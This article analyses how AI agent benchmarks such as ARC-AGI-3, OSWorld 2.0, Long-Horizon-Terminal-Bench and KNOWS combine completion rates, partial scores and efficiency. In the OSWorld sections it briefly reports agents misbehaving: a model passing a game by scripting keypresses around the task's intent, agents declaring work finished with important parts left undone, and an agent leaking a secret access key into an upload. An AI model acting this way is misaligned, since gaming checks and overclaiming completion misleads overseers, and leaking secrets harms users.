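If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, a completed level scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%. An uncompleted level scores 0. The table compares this rule with a simple ratio, *h*/*a*.

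| Agent's actions, relative to the human baseline | Simple ratio | Squared, as in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

Scoring each level separately keeps the action counts of long levels from dominating the score. In the public game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for level 1 and about fifty for level 6. Five unnecessary actions would more than double the count on level 1 but add only about a tenth on level 6.

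A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, up to a cap. Each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The cap is the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, which is (1 + 2 + … + *k*)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*) if it completed the first *k* of *n* levels. Speed on the early levels therefore can't make up for unfinished levels. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

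ARC Prize's own tests of frontier models also end a run when the agent reaches five times the human baseline on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. That is true of the level itself, but the agent also loses its chance at every later level. An agent that needed six times the baseline to work out the rules on level 2 might have played the rest of the game at human speed.

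### A five-level game

ARC Prize explains its rule with a game of five levels, whose weights add up to 15.

| Run | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, at human speed | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| Levels 1 to 3, at human speed | 6/15 | 40% |
| Levels 1 to 4, at human speed | 10/15 | 66.7% |
| All five, at human speed | 15/15 | 100% |
| All five, with twice the human's actions | (1/2)² | 25% |
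| All five, with five times the human's actions | (1/5)² | 4% |

A complete run can score below an incomplete one. An agent that finishes the game with twice the human's actions scores 25%, while one that plays at human speed but gets stuck on level 4 scores 40%. With five times the human's actions, a complete run scores less than finishing only the tutorial at human speed. To beat an agent that plays at human speed and fails only on level 5, an agent that finishes the game can use at most about 22% more actions than the human.

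Unlike an ordinary partial score, an ARC-AGI-3 score can be lower than the completion rate, because a finished game may score as little as 4%.

Actions on a level count toward the score only if the agent completes that level. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of the public game dc22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, moving between five theories that contradicted one another. With three of six levels completed, its score for the game could be at most 6/21, or 29%. It would have scored the same had it quit after one action on level 4.

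ARC Prize gives later levels more weight because an agent may pass the early ones by chance, while the later ones require a fuller understanding of the game. In a five-level game, an agent can earn at most 40% for completing three levels and 66.7% for completing four, compared with 60% and 80% if all levels had equal weight.

The weights are based on the assumption that levels get steadily harder, which the human results support better for some games than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that eight of the 11 people who played the ten-level game lf52 completed nine levels, but only four completed the tenth. In the six-level game cd82, eight of 11 players got past level 2 and all eight finished the game, even though the last level carries 29% of the weight.

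### A looser human baseline

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's performance, and no level could score above 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. Under the old rules, a lucky player could set a baseline that a careful one couldn't match, because on at least one level players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution. The 100% cap also meant that players could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall.

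Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 16, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent takes 20. The old rule sets the baseline at 10, so the agent scores 25%. The new rule sets it at 16, which raises the score to 64%. Because of the squaring, a baseline 1.6 times as high makes the score 2.56 times as high.

The best launch result in the March edition of the technical report was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April edition, that model's score rose to 0.40%, and Claude Opus 4.6 took first place with 0.50%. Over 55 games, an agent would earn roughly 0.50% by completing only the tutorial, at human speed, in six games of six levels each.

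The higher cap also means that an agent can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize wrote when it announced the change. For example, an agent that scores 115% on the first four of five levels needs only 70% on the last one, since (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70)/15 = 1. It can therefore take about 20% more actions than the human on level 5. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132% and about 68% more actions, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum.) A score of 100% does guarantee that the agent completed every level, because of the cap on each game.

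### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose quickly from July onwards. The table shows some of the leading results on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal, no tools | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 30.16% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
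| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 100.00% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists much lower scores for two other new models, 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October and 2.55% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in November.

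GPT-6 Astra has two results because ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six reasoning-effort settings. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

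OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement and described the benchmark as saturated. Many people then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including journalists at TNW, as the outlet admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained that the official test put Sol at a disadvantage. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82 with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. No frontier model on the game's leaderboard had got past level 1.

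Chollet considers such settings acceptable if a company offers them to all its customers and didn't develop them for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he told critics that different settings may create a parity problem, but that he can accept it when the settings and costs are clearly reported. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises to put a harness label on each result. Its general results table has no such label and lists 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column as 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

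### How many games did the agents finish?

Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't by itself show how many of the 55 games it finished, which could be any number from none to all. An agent could complete all but the last level of every game at human speed, finish none of the games and still score at least 71%. Another could finish all 55 games with 26% more actions than the human baseline and score 63%.

ARC Prize's analysis found that frontier models generally play within the range of human efficiency once they understand a game, which makes it more likely that Astra's finished games each scored close to 100%. If they did, the identity from the expense-claim example applies, and Astra's completion rate must have been below 62.7%. For instance, if its unfinished games earned 20% on average, it finished about 53% of the games, or 29 of 55.

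The closest thing to a published count of completed games is in ARC Prize's speed comparison of the two harnesses, which used the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both. With 80 public and semi-private games and six settings, there were 480 combinations, assuming that ARC Prize ran them all. Astra therefore finished at least about 35% of them in the Standard harness. The true share is probably not much higher, because Astra finished nearly everything in the other harness, so the 167 should include most of its Standard successes. Its Standard score, averaged over the six settings, was 45% on the semi-private games alone. The completion rate also includes the public games, which are easier and should have raised it. This suggests that Astra's completion rate in the Standard harness was lower than its score.

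When a score is near 100%, the formula limits how many games the agent can have left unfinished. Missing only the last level of a ten-level game loses 10/55 of that game's score, which lowers the average over 55 games by 0.33 percentage points. The loss is larger in a shorter game. A score above 99.7% therefore means that the agent finished all 55 games, unless some private games have more levels than any public one. Astra and GPT-6.2 scored above this threshold, at 99.9% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, so it could have left up to six games unfinished.

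Some reports do give counts of completed games or levels, mostly for the public games. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. That count excludes any other games it finished. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. The team behind Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reported that Opus 5 completed all levels in their harness and scored 99.95%. Since it completed every level, it can only have lost the remaining 0.05 percentage points by taking extra actions.

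Reporting levels and score side by side makes these results easier to interpret than the official ones, but the public games are weaker evidence of ability. Developers can study them in advance, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Whether to combine completion and speed

Critics objected soon after the launch that the squared penalty makes the score nearly binary, with agents at human speed scoring near the maximum and most others near zero. An agent that completes every level but takes four times as many actions as the human scores about 6%, which is hard to distinguish from failure.

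The launch publicity compared two different measures. ARC Prize announced that humans could solve 100% of the games, while frontier models scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. The human figure is therefore closer to the share of games solved in at least one of several attempts, while the models' figure is a score based on squared efficiency.

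ARC Prize measures efficiency because it defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. A count of completed levels can't distinguish an agent that works out the rules from one that tries everything. For example, StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview competition, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and searched widely among them. It completed 18 levels but scored only 12.58%. In its technical report, ARC Prize also argues that extra actions carry risks in the real world. It argues for squaring the ratio because a simple ratio would give an agent half marks for using twice the human's actions, and so would separate near-human play too little from wasteful play.

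These are good reasons to publish an efficiency score, but not to leave out the number of games finished. A reader who saw "18 levels, 12.58%" would know that StochasticGoose got far but played wastefully. A reader who saw only 12.58% might think it had barely got past the tutorials.

The squared penalty has mattered less for the newest models than critics feared. ARC Prize found what it describes as a "binary-like pattern", in which a model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person. These models lose most of their points on levels they never complete. ARC Prize had expected that agents would still need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

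The scoring cap now hides more differences in efficiency than the penalty does. At its maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because each level's score is capped at 115%, an agent that uses half as many actions as the human baseline scores the same as one that uses 7% fewer.

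## OSWorld 2.0 and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: two scores for the same runs

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, OSWorld 2.0 and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench publish both a partial score and a completion rate for the same runs. The two numbers are far apart on both benchmarks. The size of the gap depends on the agents and on the evaluators' decisions about which checkpoints to set, how much weight to give each one, how long a run may last, and how close to 100% counts as finished.

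### Tasks and checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 desktop-computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim, applying for a visa document, editing a video or rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first OSWorld. The benchmark uses self-hosted copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so every run starts from the same state. Some jobs change while the agent is working, for instance when a manager posts a new budget rule in the chat.

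Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have 27.25 checkpoints on average. The evaluator checks all of them at the end of the run, on the state the agent leaves behind, so the agent can take any route and do the work in any order, but it gets no credit for work it later undoes. The first OSWorld graded tasks only as pass or fail. OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit, but it counts a task as completed only if its partial score is exactly 1.00.

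The developers audited the checkpoints in several rounds. A coding agent wrote tests for each scoring program. Two people independently did each task in full and checked whether the checkpoints covered the main work and had balanced weights. Several frontier agents then attempted the task. The auditors looked for checkpoints that gave credit for work that didn't meet the request. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the waypoints, a driving route also earns credit. They also looked for checkpoints that rejected correct work, such as over a harmless formatting difference.

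A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges results that a program can't, such as whether an email suits the occasion. Its judgements make up 11.53% of the total score. In a sample of 20 tasks, it agreed with human graders on 98.5% of the checkpoints it judged. A single mistake can decide whether a task counts as completed. If all checkpoints weigh the same, the model judges about three per task on average, so it would make a mistake on at most about 5% of tasks.

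Some faults got through the audits. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000, asked the simulated user for a new certificate, and submitted the application. It still lost credit because of a fault in how the evaluator standardised answers. In another task, GPT-5.5 got a passing score in a browser game by inserting a script that read the screen and pressed the keys, although the task was meant to test whether an agent can react to a moving picture.

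### A fifth of the tasks finished

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. (No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 20.6%, but 22 out of 107 does, so one run may have no score.) It had a budget of 500 steps and could make several tool calls per step ("batched"). Since a completed task always scores 100%, the identity from the first section gives a mean score on the unfinished tasks of (54.8 − 20.6)/(100 − 20.6), or about 43%. The last column of the table shows this mean for other agents.

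| Agent | Completion rate | Partial score | Mean score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
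| MiniMax M3, one call per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with batching had nearly the same partial score, but Opus finished more tasks. Opus also finished more tasks with batching than without, while its partial score hardly changed. Someone who saw only the partial scores would conclude that batching made no difference. The two Opus results differ by only four or five finished tasks, which could be luck.

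In the developers' comparison, Opus 4.8 produced six times as many output tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was 5 points higher and its completion rate was 7.6 points higher, a relative increase of more than half. These results seem to contradict the developers' conclusion that "extra inference buys partial credit, not completion", although these are different models, so the extra tokens may not be the reason. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26, or roughly $350 and $200 per completed task.

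### Longer tasks

Completion rates fall as the tasks get longer. The table groups the tasks by how long the annotators expected a skilled person to need.

| Expected human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
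| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall decline is clear, but the groups are small. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing each of the 17 longest tasks would finish none of them about one time in six.

The effect of task length on partial scores is less clear. *OSWORLD 2.0* states that they "stay high" on the longest tasks, but it gives no average partial score for each length. In another of its analyses, the average partial score of five models was below 0.3 on 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 57% of those that take between half an hour and two hours, and 76% of those that take longer. So partial scores fall with length too, at least when the weaker models are included. The strongest agents' partial scores may fall less, and the gap between their partial and full scores may widen as tasks lengthen,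 but the published averages don't establish either.

### What keeps agents from finishing

The developers had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each run from a written summary, and people checked the labels. One of the most common problems was a final state that looked plausible or partly complete but was wrong in some detail. This label applied to 85% of GPT-5.5's runs and 84% of Opus 4.7's, which is almost every run the models didn't complete. It adds little information because it is nearly a definition of an unfinished task.

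In 83% of GPT-5.5's runs and 80% of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared the job done with important work left or without checking the result enough. Running out of steps or time was a serious problem in 24% of Opus 4.7's runs but in only one of GPT-5.5's 108, so more steps or time would have done little for GPT-5.5. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

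The mistakes were often small. In a purchase-order task, chat messages changed the budget and the approved supplier while the agent was working. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Other agents didn't use a required file format, or guessed instead of asking the user.

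Some of the missing completions are not the agents' fault. About 40% of the two models' runs have a label for a possible mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or evaluator recorded. These mismatches include expired sessions, unexpected resets and scoring faults. Nobody has published how many of these runs would otherwise have counted as complete, so the true completion rates may be somewhat higher.

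In other runs the score can be too high. The developers check some tasks for harmful side effects but report these separately from the score. One agent successfully uploaded a software project but left in a secret access key that it should have removed. Such harm doesn't necessarily lower the score, so a task can count as completed even if the agent has created a security problem for the user.

### OpenAI's 72.6%

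In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score on what OpenAI calls the offline set, so its closest counterpart is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. Comparing it with Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% on the full benchmark would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled the share of tasks they finish.

Astra's completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%, since the lower bound from the first section is zero with about 27 checkpoints per task. If Astra scored 43% on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, it finished about 52% of the tasks. If it scored 60% on them, it finished about 32%.

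Even the two partial scores aren't directly comparable, because they may cover different tasks. Judging by its name, the offline set leaves out tasks that need the live internet, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Suppose it left out 20 tasks on which Opus 4.8 averaged 30%. Opus 4.8 would then score about 60% on the remaining 88, and Astra's lead would shrink from 18 points to 12. To make the comparison fair, somebody would have to recalculate Opus 4.8's score on the offline set or run Astra on all 108 tasks.

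The two agents would also need to be tested on the same version of the benchmark, because its developers sometimes repair tasks, websites and scoring programs. The developers accept comparisons only between results from the same official release, and their own results are from the release of 24 June 2026. The step budget, the number of tool calls allowed per step and the reasoning effort should also match, or at least be reported beside each score. Opus 4.8's partial score was more than five points lower when it could make only one call per step.

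### When 95% counts as a pass

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks in a terminal, a text window in which the agent types commands. (They are a different team from the one behind Thinkingbox.) The time limit was 90 minutes. The tasks include reproducing published experiments, repairing programs that analyse climate data, and playing chess against a very strong program.

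Each task has a small number of checkpoints. The evaluator gives checkpoint *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ₖ. The task's partial score, which the benchmark calls its reward, is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

The weights are equal unless the evaluators give the final goal more. Some checkpoints are pass or fail, such as whether a set of software tests runs without errors. Others allow partial credit. For example, an agent that reproduces a published measurement gets full credit if its result is within a set tolerance, and less as the error grows. Most of the credit comes from hidden test cases, so an agent can't score well by making only the visible examples work.

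A run passes if *R* is at least 0.95. Some tolerance makes sense when checkpoints can be partly met, since an agent that gets a measurement almost right has done nearly everything the task asks. But with *K* equally weighted checkpoints, missing one completely lowers *R* by 1/*K*, so an agent can miss one and still pass only if there are at least 20. With five checkpoints, an agent that completes four needs at least 75% on the fifth to pass.

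The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) and had a mean score of 0.51. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each passed seven. The mean pass rate across all 17 models was 6.4%. By the identity, Grok 4.5's mean score on the tasks it did not pass was about 0.32, though the identity needs a small correction here because a passed task can score slightly below 1. The two models that passed no tasks, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, had mean scores of 0.25 and 0.10. Kimi K2.6 came close to passing several tasks and scored 0.94 on one.

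The pass rate depends heavily on the threshold. The next table applies several thresholds to all 782 runs, using the counts that Li and colleagues published.

| Score needed to pass | Runs that pass | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 25 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |
| 0.50 | 223 | 28.5% |

Half of the passing runs fell short of a perfect score. If a pass required 1.00, Grok 4.5's rate would drop to 19.6%, and ten of the 17 models would have no passes. If it required 0.85, the overall rate would more than double. Even the stricter rates are weak evidence of how well agents do terminal work in general, because the developers adjusted the tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the tested models.

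Most failed runs ended because time ran out. Of the 660 failed runs that the team classified, 518 (about 78%) hit the time limit while the agent was still working. In 124 (19%), the agent stopped on its own, and the rest ended in software errors. There should be 732 failed runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The runs that timed out were mostly far from complete, with mean scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

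In 14 of the 124 runs that stopped early, the agent had a score of at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes and take them as evidence that agents overestimate how much they have done. Half of the 14 come from one legal task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. All seven may be overconfident, but the hidden checks may also require something that the instructions don't make clear.

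### More time and a chance to continue

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks and the time limit to three hours. The evaluator now also scores each run every 30 minutes. The team repaired faults in the original tasks and in the harness, some of which had prevented tasks from producing a score. GPT-6 Astra did best of 15 models. It passed 37 tasks (48.1%), 33 of them with a perfect score, and had a mean score of 0.69.

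The rise from 28.3% to 48.1% reflects changes in the test conditions as well as any progress by the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both versions, passed seven of the 46 original tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 in the second, which kept those 46 tasks and added one. The doubling could come from the repairs, the extra time, or a change in what happens when an agent announces that it is done.

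In the first version, a run ends when the agent stops. In the second, the harness checks the work whenever the agent claims to have finished, and lets the run continue if the work fails. Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, and it averaged 24 claims in runs it never passed. Across all models, 92% of claims came in runs that never passed. A user without such a checker would get whatever the agent had produced at its first claim. The 48.1% is therefore a completion rate for an agent that can keep resubmitting its work.

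The mix of tasks also changed. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of a scientific or engineering program's output and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The evaluator scores these tasks on a six-stage ladder. The average score across all models is 0.653 on this ladder and 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading. The ladder average is high mainly because unfinished programs earn a lot of credit, about 55% on average if finished programs score 100%.

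| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 30 reconstruction tasks | 24 passed, mean 0.93 | 18 passed, mean 0.84 |
| 47 other tasks | 13 passed, mean 0.54 | 14 passed, mean 0.57 |
| All 77 | 37 passed, mean 0.69 | 32 passed, mean 0.67 |

Astra's overall lead comes entirely from the reconstruction tasks. A benchmark with fewer of them could have put Sol first, by both measures.

The half-hourly scores show how much results depend on the time limit. The median successful run took 57 minutes to pass, and 42% of passes came after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, which is slow but needs few steps, would have ranked ninth among the 15 models instead of fourth. In an analysis of 693 runs, the mean score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end.

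Agents also lost progress in some runs. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier work. An evaluator who kept each run's best score would give credit for progress that the agent had lost by the end.

### One run under six scoring rules

Evaluators also have to decide how to group and weigh the checks. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) use several rules side by side. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each checkpoint consists of smaller checks, such as whether the title on a title slide is in large, bold, dark orange type and whether the slide gives the presenter's name.

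A hypothetical task has four checkpoints, with 2, 2, 2 and 14 checks. In one run, the agent passes every check in the first three checkpoints and 7 of the 14 in the last. The table applies KNOWS's four measures to this run, along with two rules from other benchmarks.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| KNOWS, success rate | 1 only if all 20 checks pass | 0% |
| TheAgentCompany, one point per check | ½ × 13/20 | 32.5% |
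| ARC-AGI-3's level weights | (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) | 60% |
| KNOWS, share of checks passed | 13/20 | 65% |
| KNOWS, share of checkpoints passed in full | 3/4 | 75% |
| KNOWS, mean fraction of each checkpoint | (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 | 87.5% |

The scores differ so much because the last checkpoint contains 70% of the checks but is only one of four checkpoints. A second agent that passed all 14 checks in the last checkpoint and nothing else would score 70% by checks and only 25% by either checkpoint measure. It would beat the first agent by checks but score far below it on both checkpoint measures. Counting checks makes sense if each takes about the same effort or is worth about the same to the user, while counting checkpoints makes sense if each is an equally important part of the job.

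Gill and colleagues order their three partial measures from strictest to loosest, starting with the share of checkpoints completed and ending with the share of checks passed. The imaginary run doesn't fit that order, because its share of checks passed is the lowest of the three scores. The order is guaranteed only for the first two measures, since the share of checkpoints completed can't exceed the mean fraction passed per checkpoint.

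TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024 that simulates office work at a software company, halves the credit for unfinished tasks. A task's score is

½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × *S*,

where *S* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. An agent that misses one small detail therefore scores just under 50%, and fixing that detail takes it to 100%. Averaged over many tasks, the result is exactly halfway between the completion rate and the ordinary partial score. Under this rule Opus 4.8 would have scored 37.7% on OSWorld 2.0. The rule rewards finishing more than an ordinary partial score does, but a reader still can't recover the completion rate from the average alone.

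The best agent in the KNOWS tests, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed three of the 110 tasks (2.7%). It passed 35.4% of checkpoints in full and 64.7% of checks, and its mean checkpoint fraction was 70.0%. One of its slide decks passed 59% of checks and had a mean checkpoint fraction of 54%, although the team considered it a visual mess and practically unusable. The deck passed 14% of checkpoints in full, which was a much better guide to its quality in this case.

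The 2.7% may be too low. An expert who reviewed 100 of the evaluator's decisions agreed with 82 of them, and a KNOWS task has 24.6 checks on average. If the evaluator wrongly rejected correct work on even 5% of checks, and its errors were independent, a flawless deck would pass every check only about 28% of the time. The team's own model solutions pass every check, but the team had used them to debug the evaluators.

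## Predicting a whole task from its stages

To estimate an agent's chance of finishing a task from a partial score, an evaluator also needs to know how success on each stage (the work between one checkpoint and the next) combines into success on the whole task. The simplest method is to multiply the success rates of the stages.

### The product rule

Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the repairs don't affect one another, its chance of making all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use this example to argue that an agent may have a low completion rate on a long task just because it has more chances to fail, not because it has particular trouble with length.

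In general, let *q*ᵢ be the chance of passing stage *i* when the agent has passed all the earlier ones. The chance of finishing *n* stages is

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If the rates come from complete runs, this is true by definition. It becomes a prediction when the evaluator measures each stage separately, by starting the agent there with the earlier work already in place. The predicted completion rate falls quickly as stages are added:

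| Success rate per stage | 4 stages | 10 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

The partial score depends on how the stages are connected. If the agent can attempt all four repairs even when some fail, it averages 80%. If each repair depends on the previous one, the agent can't complete any more repairs after its first failure, and its average falls to (80 + 64 + 51 + 41)/4, or 59%. Its completion rate is 41% in both cases.

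The rule requires the chance of passing each stage given success on the earlier ones, but evaluators often know only the overall rate for each stage. If four repairs each succeed in 80% of runs, the bounds from the first section allow any completion rate from 20% to 80%. The rate is 20% if no run has more than one failed repair, and 80% if all the failures fall in the same runs.

Averaging over different tasks causes a further error, as it does with repeated runs. If the agent passes every stage on half of its four-stage tasks and passes each stage 60% of the time on the other half, its average stage rate is 80%. Raising that to the fourth power again gives an estimate of 41%, but the true completion rate is 56%, the mean of 100% and 13%. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the stage rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

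### Three assumptions

When the rates come from separate tests, the rule assumes a fixed path, no recovery from failure, and compatible starting states, all of which real agents can violate.

On a fixed path, the agent must complete every stage in order. Suppose a software change has three stages: altering the database, then the storage code, then the interface. An agent might instead leave the database alone and translate the data in the interface. It would fail the first checkpoint but still deliver a working program, so multiplying the stage success rates would underestimate its chance of completing the whole task.

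Multiplying the stage success rates also gives too low an estimate when an agent can recover from failures. If the agent in the example notices half of its failed repairs and retries each of those once, with the same 80% chance of success, its success rate per repair rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 88%. Its chance of finishing all four repairs rises from 41% to 60%.

Predictions from separate stage tests are usually too high when the stages' starting states don't match those in a complete run. To test the third repair separately, an evaluator normally starts the agent from a program in which someone else has made the first two correctly. In a complete run, the agent starts from its own repairs, which may have passed their tests but left the program in a different condition. A prepared start can show the agent where one stage ends and the next begins, which it would otherwise have to work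 out. Four separate tests may also allow more total time than one complete run.

Peng and colleagues suggest using a simulation instead of multiplying stage success rates when a task has branches, retries or stages that change one another's difficulty. The evaluator estimates how often the agent moves from one state to another, including back to an earlier one, and uses those estimates to simulate many runs. Estimating these rates takes far more data than estimating four success rates.

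### The horizon residual

Suppose the agent with the predicted 41% finishes all four repairs in only 10% of its complete runs. Peng and colleagues measure the mismatch by the horizon residual,

Γ = ln(*P*predicted / *P*observed).

Here Γ = ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent finished about a quarter as often as predicted from its results on separate repairs. A residual of zero means the prediction was right. A negative residual means the agent did better in complete runs than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes or learned something useful along the way.

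If the evaluator also records each stage in the complete runs, the residual splits into a sum. For each stage the contribution is ln(*q*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the success rate in complete runs that had passed the earlier stages. Peng and colleagues give contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 as an illustration, which correspond to these rates:

| Repair | Success from a clean start | Success in a complete run | Contribution |
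|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The third repair has the largest shortfall, so it is a sensible place to start looking for the mistake. The mistake may still have happened earlier, for example if the agent damaged a file during the first repair and needed that file only for the third. The later rows are also based on few runs, since only about 14 of 100 complete runs would reach the fourth repair with the first three correct.

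The residual shows that complete runs differ from separate stages, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have lost track of the goal in a long conversation, damaged the program, or skipped a check it would have made on a shorter job. To find the cause, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, for instance by clearing the conversation between repairs while keeping the agent's code. Peng and colleagues warn against inferring causes from correlations. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very large software tasks, the harness condensed the conversation midway through 71 runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Condensing may have caused the failures, or it may have happened mostly in runs that were already going badly.

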